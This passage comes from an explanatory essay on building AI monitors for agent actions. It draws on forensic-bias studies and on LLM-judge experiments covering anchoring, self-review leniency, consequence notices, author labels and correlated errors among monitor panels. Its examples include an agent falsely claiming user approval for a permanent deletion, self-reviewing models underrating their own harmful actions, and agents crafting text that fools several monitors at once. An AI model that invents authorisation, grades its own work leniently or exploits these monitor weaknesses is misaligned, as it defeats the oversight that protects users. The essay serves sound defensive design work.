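The criticism is fair to LSU-E, but the experiments still matter to anyone who plans to delay misleading material instead of removing it. In both experiments, participants made a structured judgment and then a freer one, and no rule limited how far the second could depart from the first. An early record can therefore stay sound while the final decision is biased. If LSU helps, much of the benefit may come from its restrictions on changes, which neither experiment included.

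Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, tracked the eyes of 85 working document examiners as they compared signatures in five presentation formats. Examiners spent about three times as long looking at the signatures under sequential unmasking as when they saw the known signatures first, largely because the format showed them repeated pairings. Accuracy also varied between formats, but so did the type and complexity of the signatures, so the effect of order is hard to isolate.

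Asking for a verdict partway through the evidence can change the final verdict. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Everyone rated the suspect's guilt at the end, and in half of the cases they also rated it after the first part. Whichever part came last had more influence on the final rating, and this effect was stronger when people had also given a rating partway through. The legal professionals showed both effects, and the study found no clear evidence that they were less affected than laypeople.

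Other experiments have had the opposite result. In one described by Otgaar and colleagues, students playing jurors tended to stick to their tentative verdicts. So a tentative verdict can either anchor people or make them overreact to later evidence. The finding from Poland suggests a risk in sequential procedures, which put the least trustworthy material last, where it may have the most influence.

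### A staged version of the branches case

An operator could adapt LSU-E to AI monitors by revealing the transcript in stages. The version below is based on the forensic procedure but is untested.

| Step | What the software reveals | What a careful monitor might record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's messages and the bare delete command | Block, fairly confident. The deletion is permanent, and the user never mentioned shared branches. |
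| 2 | The list of branches that the server returned | Block, very confident. Colleagues changed some of these branches this week. |
| 3 | The agent's claim that the user had approved | Block, very confident. No message from the user contains this approval. |

The order roughly follows the three LSU-E criteria. The command and the user's request are essential to the decision, and the agent can't easily slant them. The branch list is relevant too, but other people chose the names in it. The agent's explanation has the most biasing power, and it is the least relevant once the monitor has the user's messages.

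A stricter version would show the monitor only the command and have it record what the command does before it reads the request. This would be closer to examining the trace before the reference material. It might stop the monitor from assuming that an ambiguous command does what the user wanted, but it would add a step.

Suppose the monitor changes its verdict to "allow" at step 3. A reviewer knows that only the agent's explanation is new, and can read the monitor's recorded reason. If the reason is simply that the user had approved, the monitor has probably accepted an unsupported claim. But the explanation may instead have cited a message that the monitor overlooked, such as "include the ones on the server", which the reviewer can confirm in seconds by reading the message. A monitor that reads everything at once and answers "allow" gives the reviewer much less information for checking the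 verdict.

A change from "allow" to "block" needs different treatment. The agent might write that it guessed which branches were old, and a monitor has good reason to take such an admission seriously. The software could therefore let the agent's explanation make a verdict stricter, but have a person or a separate check review any proposed change from "block" to "allow", at least when the monitor had been confident in its first verdict.

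Experiments on LLM judges give some support to using confidence this way. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, misleading cues rarely reversed a decision model's most confident verdicts. If monitors behave similarly, reversals of confident verdicts will be rare enough for people to review. Low confidence at step 1 would be a reason to ask the user before the monitor reads the agent's account.

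Staging can't correct a mistake at step 1 that later material doesn't expose. If the monitor wrongly assumes that "old branches" includes the shared ones, it may allow the deletion at every step, and the unchanged verdicts will look reassuring. Staging also depends on the software labeling the material correctly. If another agent wrote the message labeled "user", the monitor will see that agent's framing first.

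### How earlier verdicts affect later ones

Operators sometimes put many cases through a single conversation because this is cheaper. The monitor then sees the earlier cases and its verdicts on them, and those verdicts can affect the next one.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments", measured this with 84,088 calls to 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each test item appeared both alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran every condition ten times and compared how often the models gave each answer with and without the earlier items.

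On average, the history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points towards whichever answer was more common in the history. This is a small standardised effect (*d* = 0.17, ignoring the sign). It was larger for code review (0.25) than for meals (0.13) or comments (0.12). It was also more than twice as large for items on which a model's answers varied without a history as for items on which the model always gave the same answer (0.36 against 0.15). A history of mostly "no" had about 1.5 times the effect of a history of mostly "yes", and even a balanced history made "no" more likely.

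Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided answers in a long conversation made no difference. Clearing the conversation every 50 cases therefore won't solve the problem. Stronger models were only somewhat less affected. The figure was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for GPT-5.2, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.17 across three Claude models.

These estimates are less certain than the number of calls suggests. Temkit could not classify about 7% of the responses, and the overall effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on how those are counted. Under the paper's formula, a negative score means a shift away from the history, but Temkit interprets the negative average as a shift towards it. The formula probably has the wrong sign. The models also gave short answers with little or no prior reasoning, so a monitor that reasons at length might behave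 differently.

Nearly all the ordinary actions a monitor reviews are acceptable, so a shared conversation would fill up with "allow" verdicts. If the average shift applied, a monitor that would otherwise block a doubtful deletion in 80 of 100 readings would block it in about 75. The real drop might be smaller, because approving histories have less influence. After a burst of attacks, the monitor might block harmless work. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which would remove the effect in both directions. Where that is too expensive, he suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", though some drift towards "no" would remain.

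### One conversation or fresh calls

Starting each case afresh does not determine how a monitor should handle the steps within a case. Temkit's experiment does not settle this either, because the earlier answers concerned other items. Seeing its own verdict on the same deletion could affect a monitor more strongly, since defending that verdict is a natural way to continue the text. The monitor could also overreact to the newest material, as the Polish judges did.

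| | One conversation | A fresh call for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its earlier verdicts | Yes | No |
| Main risk | It defends an early mistake | It accepts the agent's story as if it had never doubted it |
| Meaning of a changed verdict | It abandoned a recorded position and can explain why | The new material or chance made the difference |
| Calls for three steps | Three, one after another | Three, at the same time if necessary |

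If each stage uses a fresh call, the last call reads the user's messages, the tool outputs and the agent's explanation together, as an ordinary monitor would, so the order of disclosure doesn't protect it. The protection comes from the surrounding software, which keeps the earlier verdicts and prevents the last call from overturning a confident block.

Chance is a bigger problem with fresh calls. If a monitor were as inconsistent as the newest judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests on ordinary user requests, roughly 20 to 90 verdicts in 1,000 cases would change by chance alone. An operator would have to repeat the calls for a case before attributing a change to the agent's explanation.

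Fresh calls also process more text. Let *a* be the length of the user's messages and the command, *b* that of the tool outputs and *c* that of the agent's explanation. The calls read *a*, *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + *c*, so

total text read = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

If these lengths are 2,000, 20,000 and 3,000 tokens, the three calls read 49,000 tokens in total, compared with 25,000 for a single reading. A conversation can get close to 25,000 if the system reuses its work on the earlier text, and fresh calls can avoid some of the repetition in the same way. But a conversation takes longer than simultaneous fresh calls, because each step has to wait for the previous one. If every call takes three seconds, the agent waits nine seconds instead of about three.

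Most actions may not need all three steps. If the monitor confidently allows 90% of actions at step 1 and the software stops there, the average falls to 1.2 calls per action (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). But the monitor then misses any danger in those actions that only the tool outputs would reveal, such as a harmful script that the user has innocently asked the agent to run.

An operator could also combine the two designs. Fresh calls would produce the verdicts, and if the last verdict was more lenient than the earlier one, an extra call would include both and require the monitor to quote the user's message that justified the change. Ordinary software could then check that the user wrote those words, which would catch an invented approval but not a genuine approval that didn't cover the action.

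## Should a monitor know whose work it is judging and what is at stake?

Some facts about a case come from outside the transcript. In the instructions, the operator may tell the monitor which model did the work, who asked for the review, or what will happen to the agent if it fails. Forensic experts often know similar facts about their cases, such as which side is paying them.

### The side that pays

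Many American states can confine sexual offenders after their prison terms if experts judge them dangerous enough. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) used this kind of assessment to test whether experts favour whoever hired them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard risk measures if they agreed to do paid work on case files. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back three weeks later. A lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, claiming to work for the prosecution with half and for the defence with the other half. They all then scored the same past cases, and only four guessed that the job was an experiment.

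Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on a 40-point psychopathy checklist than those who thought they were working for the defence. Across all possible pairs of a prosecution expert and a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would produce less than 3% of the time. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) gives standardised effects of up to *d* = 0.85, which means a typical prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80% of defence experts. Scores differed less on the second measure, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

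Besides knowing who employed them, the experts heard slightly slanted remarks and hints of more paid work from the lawyers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a short working relationship, and knowing only the employer's name might have had a smaller effect. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* adds that not every expert showed the bias.

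Later results are weaker. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a deliberately ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant also received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not clearly differ (*p* = 0.06). But people working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1. A structured method of comparing rival explanations did not reduce this difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that shared the same letters, only one of which produced the bias.

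Hiding which side hired an expert would not remove every difference between the two sides' experts, because experts also choose their cases. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9% would work on death penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and they tended to oppose the penalty strongly. Operators can create a similar problem when they select an AI monitor. If a company tries five monitors and keeps the one that interrupts its programmers least, it may have chosen a lenient monitor before hiding anything from it.

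The reason for a review can also suggest an answer. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) gives the example of a referral which mentions that a defendant may be faking mental illness. The evaluator may then look for signs of faking and overlook real symptoms. An operator who introduces a transcript with "a customer complained about this agent" might bias a monitor in a similar way, though none of the experiments on models described below tested this.

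### Models that grade their own work

Operators often ask a model to check what it has just done, such as when a programming agent reviews its own code before anyone accepts it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared such self-reviews with reviews of the same work in a new conversation.

In the neutral version of the test, the action appeared in a message marked as the user's. In the other versions, the model rated the action right after producing it, either in the same message or in reply to a follow-up question. The researchers tested ten models on tasks such as repairing real software, writing code after reading a planted comment that asked for something insecure, and handling company email that contained confidential documents.

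The repair task gives the clearest results, because software tests established which repairs worked. When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working repair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave the rating in reply to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in one message. The ratings of failed repairs rose more than those of working ones, so raising the pass mark would not fully correct the problem.

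The bias also affected judgments of safety. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite shift was five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

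When insecure code appeared in a user message, telling the model that it or another model had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The conversation's structure had a larger effect, which was strongest when the model really had produced the work. An operator can therefore avoid much of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation. In the branches case, this means sending the user's messages and the delete command to a fresh call instead of asking the agent afterwards whether the deletion was a good idea.

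The bias is easy to miss in testing. When models rated repairs by another model, they distinguished good repairs from bad ones as well in the follow-up format as in the neutral one. A developer who tests a self-review system on a fixed set of code from other sources may therefore overestimate how well it will work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long sessions is unknown.

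A new conversation may not prevent self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) offered a simpler explanation, that models prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. If so, a monitor could favour an agent of the same type without knowing who wrote the text.

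### The author's name

Stated authorship can matter more when the material is political. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with a stated author, such as "a person from China" or one of the four models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

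With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. In one case, Deepseek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support China's official position.

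Three of the four models also agreed less with a statement when the prompt said they had written it. This is the opposite of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, and it adds to the evidence that models react differently to being told they wrote something than to seeing the work in their own turns of a conversation.

Judging whether a user authorised a command is very different from agreeing with an opinion, and the nationality of whoever typed "clean up old branches" may not affect the monitor's verdict at all. Nationality labels are a more obvious risk for monitors that check political conversations for misuse. The earlier experiments with labels on answers and stories found little sign of ethnic bias, so an operator should not assume that a result for one kind of label and material holds for another.

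### What follows from the verdict

Forensic verdicts can affect the people who give them or their colleagues. Dror suggests that pathologists may be reluctant to call a death in police custody a homicide, because a finding of "natural" or "undetermined" often avoids a full investigation.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether LLM judges react to what their verdicts will cause. They collected 1,520 answers to questions, many of them about dangerous subjects. Some answers were safe, some were refusals, some were subtly harmful or misleading, and some were openly harmful. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The neutral set said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The others added a short notice about the models under evaluation:

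- models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining
- models with consistently low scores would be permanently withdrawn
- models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users

The notices mostly made the judges more lenient. The largest change on the two safety benchmarks was for DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers with the neutral instructions and 23.3% with the notice about millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this notice would make judges stricter, because it promised a reward for high scores instead of a penalty for low ones. The threat of permanent withdrawal lowered DeepSeek-R1's flagging rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

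The typical effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the three judges, but their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks imply averages between about 0.3 and 2.6. Of the 72 comparisons in those results, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness, and 10 did not change. On one of the benchmarks the judges also tended to flag fewer safe answers, so part of the effect looks like a shift in the threshold for flagging. The experiment did not test a notice of similar length about something harmless, so some of the change may come from adding any official-sounding text.

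Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the notices, and found none. This fits the earlier finding that models' explanations rarely mention the labels that sway them. But the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in reasoning about harmful answers, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work properly.

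These notices described how the verdict would affect the model under evaluation, but a monitor often needs to know the effects of the action itself. In the branches case, it matters whether the server keeps a copy of deleted branches, because a user who makes a vague request is less likely to have meant something irreversible. Whether a refusal will count against the agent in its next round of training has no bearing on what the user meant.

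### What to hide and what to keep

Software can easily remove a name or a job title, but it can't remove every clue about whose work it is or what is at stake. A file path may contain the user's name, a comment may have the recognisable style of a particular model, and a server called "production" reveals that real customers depend on it. Removing the agent's prose, as Anthropic does, also removes much of the agent's style, because a bare delete command has little.

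The monitor needs some facts about identity, such as whether the user has the right to delete the team's branches. If the user doesn't, even a clear request does not authorise the agent to delete them. The monitor doesn't need to know that the user is a senior engineer, and that title could bias its verdict, since a code author's standing changed models' verdicts on identical code in the experiment on code security. An operator can replace the title with the specific permission it is supposed to indicate, taken from the system that controls access to the server.

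| Fact in the branches case | Show it to the monitor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's account may delete shared branches | Yes, from the access system | A request from someone without this right is not enough |
| Who created each branch | Yes, as "the user", "colleague A" and so on | The user may have meant only their own branches |
| Whether the server keeps deleted branches | Yes | It helps to interpret a vague request |
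| The user's name, nationality and job title | No | The permission covers what matters |
| Which model the agent uses | No | The command has the same effect whichever model issued it |
| Who asked for the review, and why | Usually not | A complaint may suggest the answer, though it may also contain evidence |
| What a block will mean for the agent or the company | No | It does not change what the user authorised |

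Replacing names with consistent substitutes such as "colleague A" works better than deleting them, because it preserves the information that three of the branches belong to the same person. If a complaint contains evidence, such as a colleague's report that a branch was still in use, a person or program could pass that evidence to the monitor without the accusation.

Hiding the agent's model from the monitor withholds relevant information. If a model is known to delete things without permission, its actions deserve more suspicion. But the operator can allow for this after the monitor has judged the case, just as a court can weigh a suspect's record after an examiner has compared the fingerprints.

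### Setting the threshold outside the monitor

There is a good argument for telling a monitor what is at stake. A monitor deciding whether to allow a deletion should require more certainty when a mistake would be disastrous, so it needs to know whether the deletion would affect a scratch folder or a hospital's records.

The argument is right about the decision, but the monitor doesn't have to make the whole decision. It can estimate how likely it is that the user did not authorise the action, and ordinary software can compare the estimate with a threshold that depends on the stakes. Let *q* be this probability, *L* the cost of wrongly allowing the action, and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *qL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

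*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a wrong block does 1 unit of harm, because the programmer has to stop and confirm the request. If the server keeps deleted branches for a month, wrongly allowing the deletion might do 9 units of harm, and the software should block at any probability above 10%. If the deletion is permanent and wrongly allowing it does 99 units of harm, the threshold is 1%. With an estimate of 5%, the software would allow the first deletion and block the second.

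CAISI's system for finding cheating already has an external threshold, since its reviewer models score cases and CAISI reports those that average at least 5. An operator can change such a threshold without rerunning the monitor, and can set different thresholds for a hobbyist and a bank. The effect of a warning in the monitor's instructions is less predictable. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the judges became more lenient on average even when their instructions called the review "a critical safety audit".

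The formula requires a probability, and a language model's score may not be one. The operator can convert scores to probabilities by checking past cases. If 1,000 earlier actions received a score of 2 out of 10 and 30 of them turned out to be unauthorised, a score of 2 corresponds to about 3%. Setting a very low threshold requires checking many cases, because 100 cases with a true rate of 1% will contain only about one unauthorised action. If the monitor gives nearly everything a 1 or a 10, the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

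An external threshold also can't correct an already distorted score. If an agent reviews its own dangerous action and rates the risk as 0, no useful threshold will catch it. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who choose thresholds using other models' work may miss their targets when the monitor starts rating its own.

Under some policies, the monitor judges both how severe an action is and whether the user authorised it. The operator can request these judgments in separate calls and have software combine them, so that an alarming command does not affect how the monitor interprets the user's words. High stakes may also justify examining the evidence more carefully, which the software can also arrange by sending permanent deletions to a stronger monitor or running the monitor several times.

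## When does a second check add real protection?

An operator who doesn't trust one monitor with a permanent deletion can have a second monitor check the first one's verdict. The second monitor reduces misses only if it catches bad cases that the first lets through. In the Mayfield case, a second FBI examiner, a unit chief and the court's own expert all agreed with a wrong fingerprint match.

### Blind and nonblind verification

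Forensic laboratories call a second examination "verification." In a typical firearms case at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). In a blind verification, the laboratory hides them from the second examiner.

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, know of only one study that has compared blind and nonblind verification in firearms work. In that study of real European casework, Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If nonblind verifiers disagreed in 4% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 17%. The effect was stronger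 when the first examiner was senior to the second, which suggests that some verifiers were deferring to a colleague. But nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have exposed errors, while others may have arisen because two people often judge a hard comparison differently.

Houston's figures have the same limitation. Its firearms section completed 40 blind verifications between late 2015 and the end of 2018, or about one a month. In eight, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to consult each other. They always came to an agreement, so the laboratory never needed a third examiner. The examiners knew they were taking part in a blind verification, which may have made them more careful than usual. A consultation also gives a senior examiner another chance to prevail, although Houston's section manager records both conclusions before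 the discussion starts.

Scurich and Albright call nonblind verification "worse than ineffective". A second examiner who already knows the first examiner's conclusion adds little evidence by agreeing with it, but the agreement makes it look as if two experts reached the conclusion independently. In a 2023 proficiency test they cite, examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun. None did, but 22% of the examiners matched at least one bullet to the gun. One of these examiners had asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the conclusion, agreed without further discussion.

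Scurich and Albright also cite an error in real casework at Rhode Island's crime laboratory in 2024. Three examiners declared a match even though basic features, of the same kind as a gun's caliber, ruled it out. Scurich and Albright attribute the error to a poor understanding of those features, but do not say whether any of the three worked blind. The case shows that three examiners can agree on an impossible match, but not whether nonblind verification was to blame. If all three had the same gap in their training, hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the others might not have helped.

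A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, investigated the 2023 test before Scurich and Albright's article appeared. It concluded that some examiners had let irrelevant expectations influence them, some had misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive answers, and others had treated a lack of clear differences as a match. It recommended improving the tests and educating examiners. Scurich and Albright think this explanation puts too much weight on individual failings and too little on how laboratories and tests work, including nonblind verification.

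A verifier who reads the first examiner's notes can notice a mislabelled item or a conclusion that the notes don't support, which a blind verifier can't, so "worse than ineffective" is too strong as a general rule. The harm comes from presenting this kind of review as an independent examination. According to Dror, an Oregon court in April 2024 barred the prosecution from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified a conclusion, because the second examiner already knew the first one's conclusion.

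### How often do examiners repeat each other's mistakes?

Even a blind verifier may repeat the first examiner's mistake, because a badly smudged print is hard for everyone. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 72 examiners prints they had already compared about seven months earlier, without telling them the prints were repeats. The researchers knew which prints came from the same finger.

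In the original test, these examiners had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the true matches. They repeated 30% of the 226 errors of this kind that they saw again. Using the answers that other examiners had given for the same prints, Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would repeat only 19% of them and contradict 81%. If a laboratory checked every such decision, the share of true matches wrongly ruled out twice would be:

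- 2.7% if the same examiner checked it months later
- 1.7% if another examiner checked it blind
- 0.8% if the two examiners' errors were unrelated (8.8% of 8.8%)

Blind verification therefore works well here, but two examiners share about twice as many errors as they would by chance.

When examiners changed their minds about the 226 errors, they also did not usually reach the right answer. They called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable in 111 cases and recognised the true match in 47. Blind verifiers would also often dispute correct decisions. When examiners declared a match and rated the comparison difficult, others reached the same conclusion only 55% of the time, although nearly all of the matches were genuine. For easier comparisons the figure was 85%. A laboratory that verified everything blind would spend much of its time discussing correct conclusions.

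False matches, which can lead to an innocent person's conviction, were too rare to support an estimate. The original test produced six, and no other examiner reproduced any of them. Unlike the experts who repeated the false match to Mayfield, these examiners did not know anyone else's conclusion.

### How an earlier score affects an LLM judge

An operator can blind a second monitor to the first verdict by leaving it out of the prompt. But when software passes the same work through several rounds of review, earlier scores can easily stay in the text. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this leads to anchoring, in which a number or verdict seen earlier influences a later judgment.

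They asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Each model saw every text in three conditions:

- No information about earlier reviews
- A note that the text was a revision
- The same note with an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random from below 4

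The earlier score was unrelated to the text's quality, but nothing the models were given indicated this. Kapetanovic and colleagues obtained 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 calls. The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the one with no information.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
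| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Model size didn't predict resistance, since the smallest Llama model's scores moved most and the middle one's moved least. On its own, the note about a revision generally had a smaller effect. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the remaining difference may not be due entirely to the earlier score. For GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a poor earlier review than to how poor it was.

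The average change was smallest for code review (−0.05, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text). This is mildly reassuring for monitors of programming agents, although Shahriar and colleagues found that an earlier scan result changed models' verdicts on whether code was safe.

A second experiment more closely resembles a monitor's work. A company's system had sorted 441 messages from messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then rechecked the messages. Of the 222 that the system had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when the prompt left out the system's label, but only 25 when the prompt included it, a 48% reduction.

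For the other 219 messages, which the system had classified correctly, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the false label. All 219 messages were drifting or prohibited, so a false label could mark one as compliant, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor.

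Warning the model to ignore earlier reviews had mixed results. The warning worked well on these 219 messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label. On the 222 messages that the system had got wrong, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 66 when it didn't see the earlier label and 50, about a quarter fewer, when it did. The warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Seeing the earlier score lowered its own score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

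All eight models are at least a generation old. The newest LLM judges have become much better at ignoring claims about majority opinion, and they may also have become better at ignoring earlier scores. But Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant earlier scores wherever the workflow allows it, and this takes less work than testing a warning on every new model and task.

### When two checks miss the same case

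Suppose a second monitor never sees the first one's verdict, and the software blocks an action if either monitor objects. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that accept the same false claim, and it applies to any two checkers. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates, then

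share of bad cases that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is what both monitors would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap because the same cases are hard for both. The correlation ρ is 0 if one monitor's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same cases.

The table applies this to two monitors that each miss 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 0.4% of acceptable ones, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode. It uses the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and assumes that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

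| | Dangerous actions missed | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 17% | 83 | 400 |
| Two monitors, ρ = 0 | 2.9% | 97 | 798 |
| Two monitors, ρ = 0.5 | about 10% | 90 | 599 |
| Two monitors, ρ = 1 | 17% | 83 | 400 |

Unrelated monitors almost double the number of false alarms, because they seldom raise the same ones. Correlated monitors add fewer false alarms but also catch fewer dangerous actions. In both cases, each extra dangerous action caught costs about 28 extra false alarms. (Auto mode's own two stages have the opposite effect, because it blocks an action only if both object.)

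If all the examiners are equally accurate, the results for fingerprint examiners imply a correlation of roughly 0.11 between two people and 0.23 between one person's first and second attempts. Averages like these can be misleading for monitors, because an agent that learns to write text that fools both monitors can raise the correlation in the cases that matter.

### Panels of language models

Measured correlations between language models' errors are considerably higher than 0.11. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLM judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If two monitors had that correlation and each missed 17% of dangerous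 actions, about 8.4% of dangerous actions would get past both.

For a larger panel, a standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. With *n* judges,

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. People are more varied, and Kohli estimates that panels of ten provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this kind of question, though the estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

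Reasoning step by step made the models' errors more alike, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. An operator who asks every monitor to reason at length may therefore gain less from having several.

Kohli's panel did about as well as its best judge on one set of questions (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions about law. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

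A panel can be useful even with a low number of effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which deals with labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. A majority vote works better when the members are close in ability, because otherwise weaker members can outvote a much stronger one. An operator who wants to rely on the best judge alone also has to identify it first, which requires a test with known answers.

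Monitors also don't have to decide by majority vote. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the researchers couldn't tell which one without the answers. A monitoring system can still make some use of a correct minority answer by sending a case to a person whenever any monitor flags it, if reviewers can handle the false alarms.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors more independent, but less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the two most similar judges on that panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. In one version of their test, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36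 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for particular pairs, so measuring a pair's shared errors is far more informative than checking who made the models.

Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors good enough to deploy had more similar blind spots than weak monitors did. It also found that groups of monitors chosen for the variety of their errors did not beat the single best monitor. The paper cites an earlier study in which groups did beat their individual members, and recommends that operators repeat the comparison with the monitors they plan to use.

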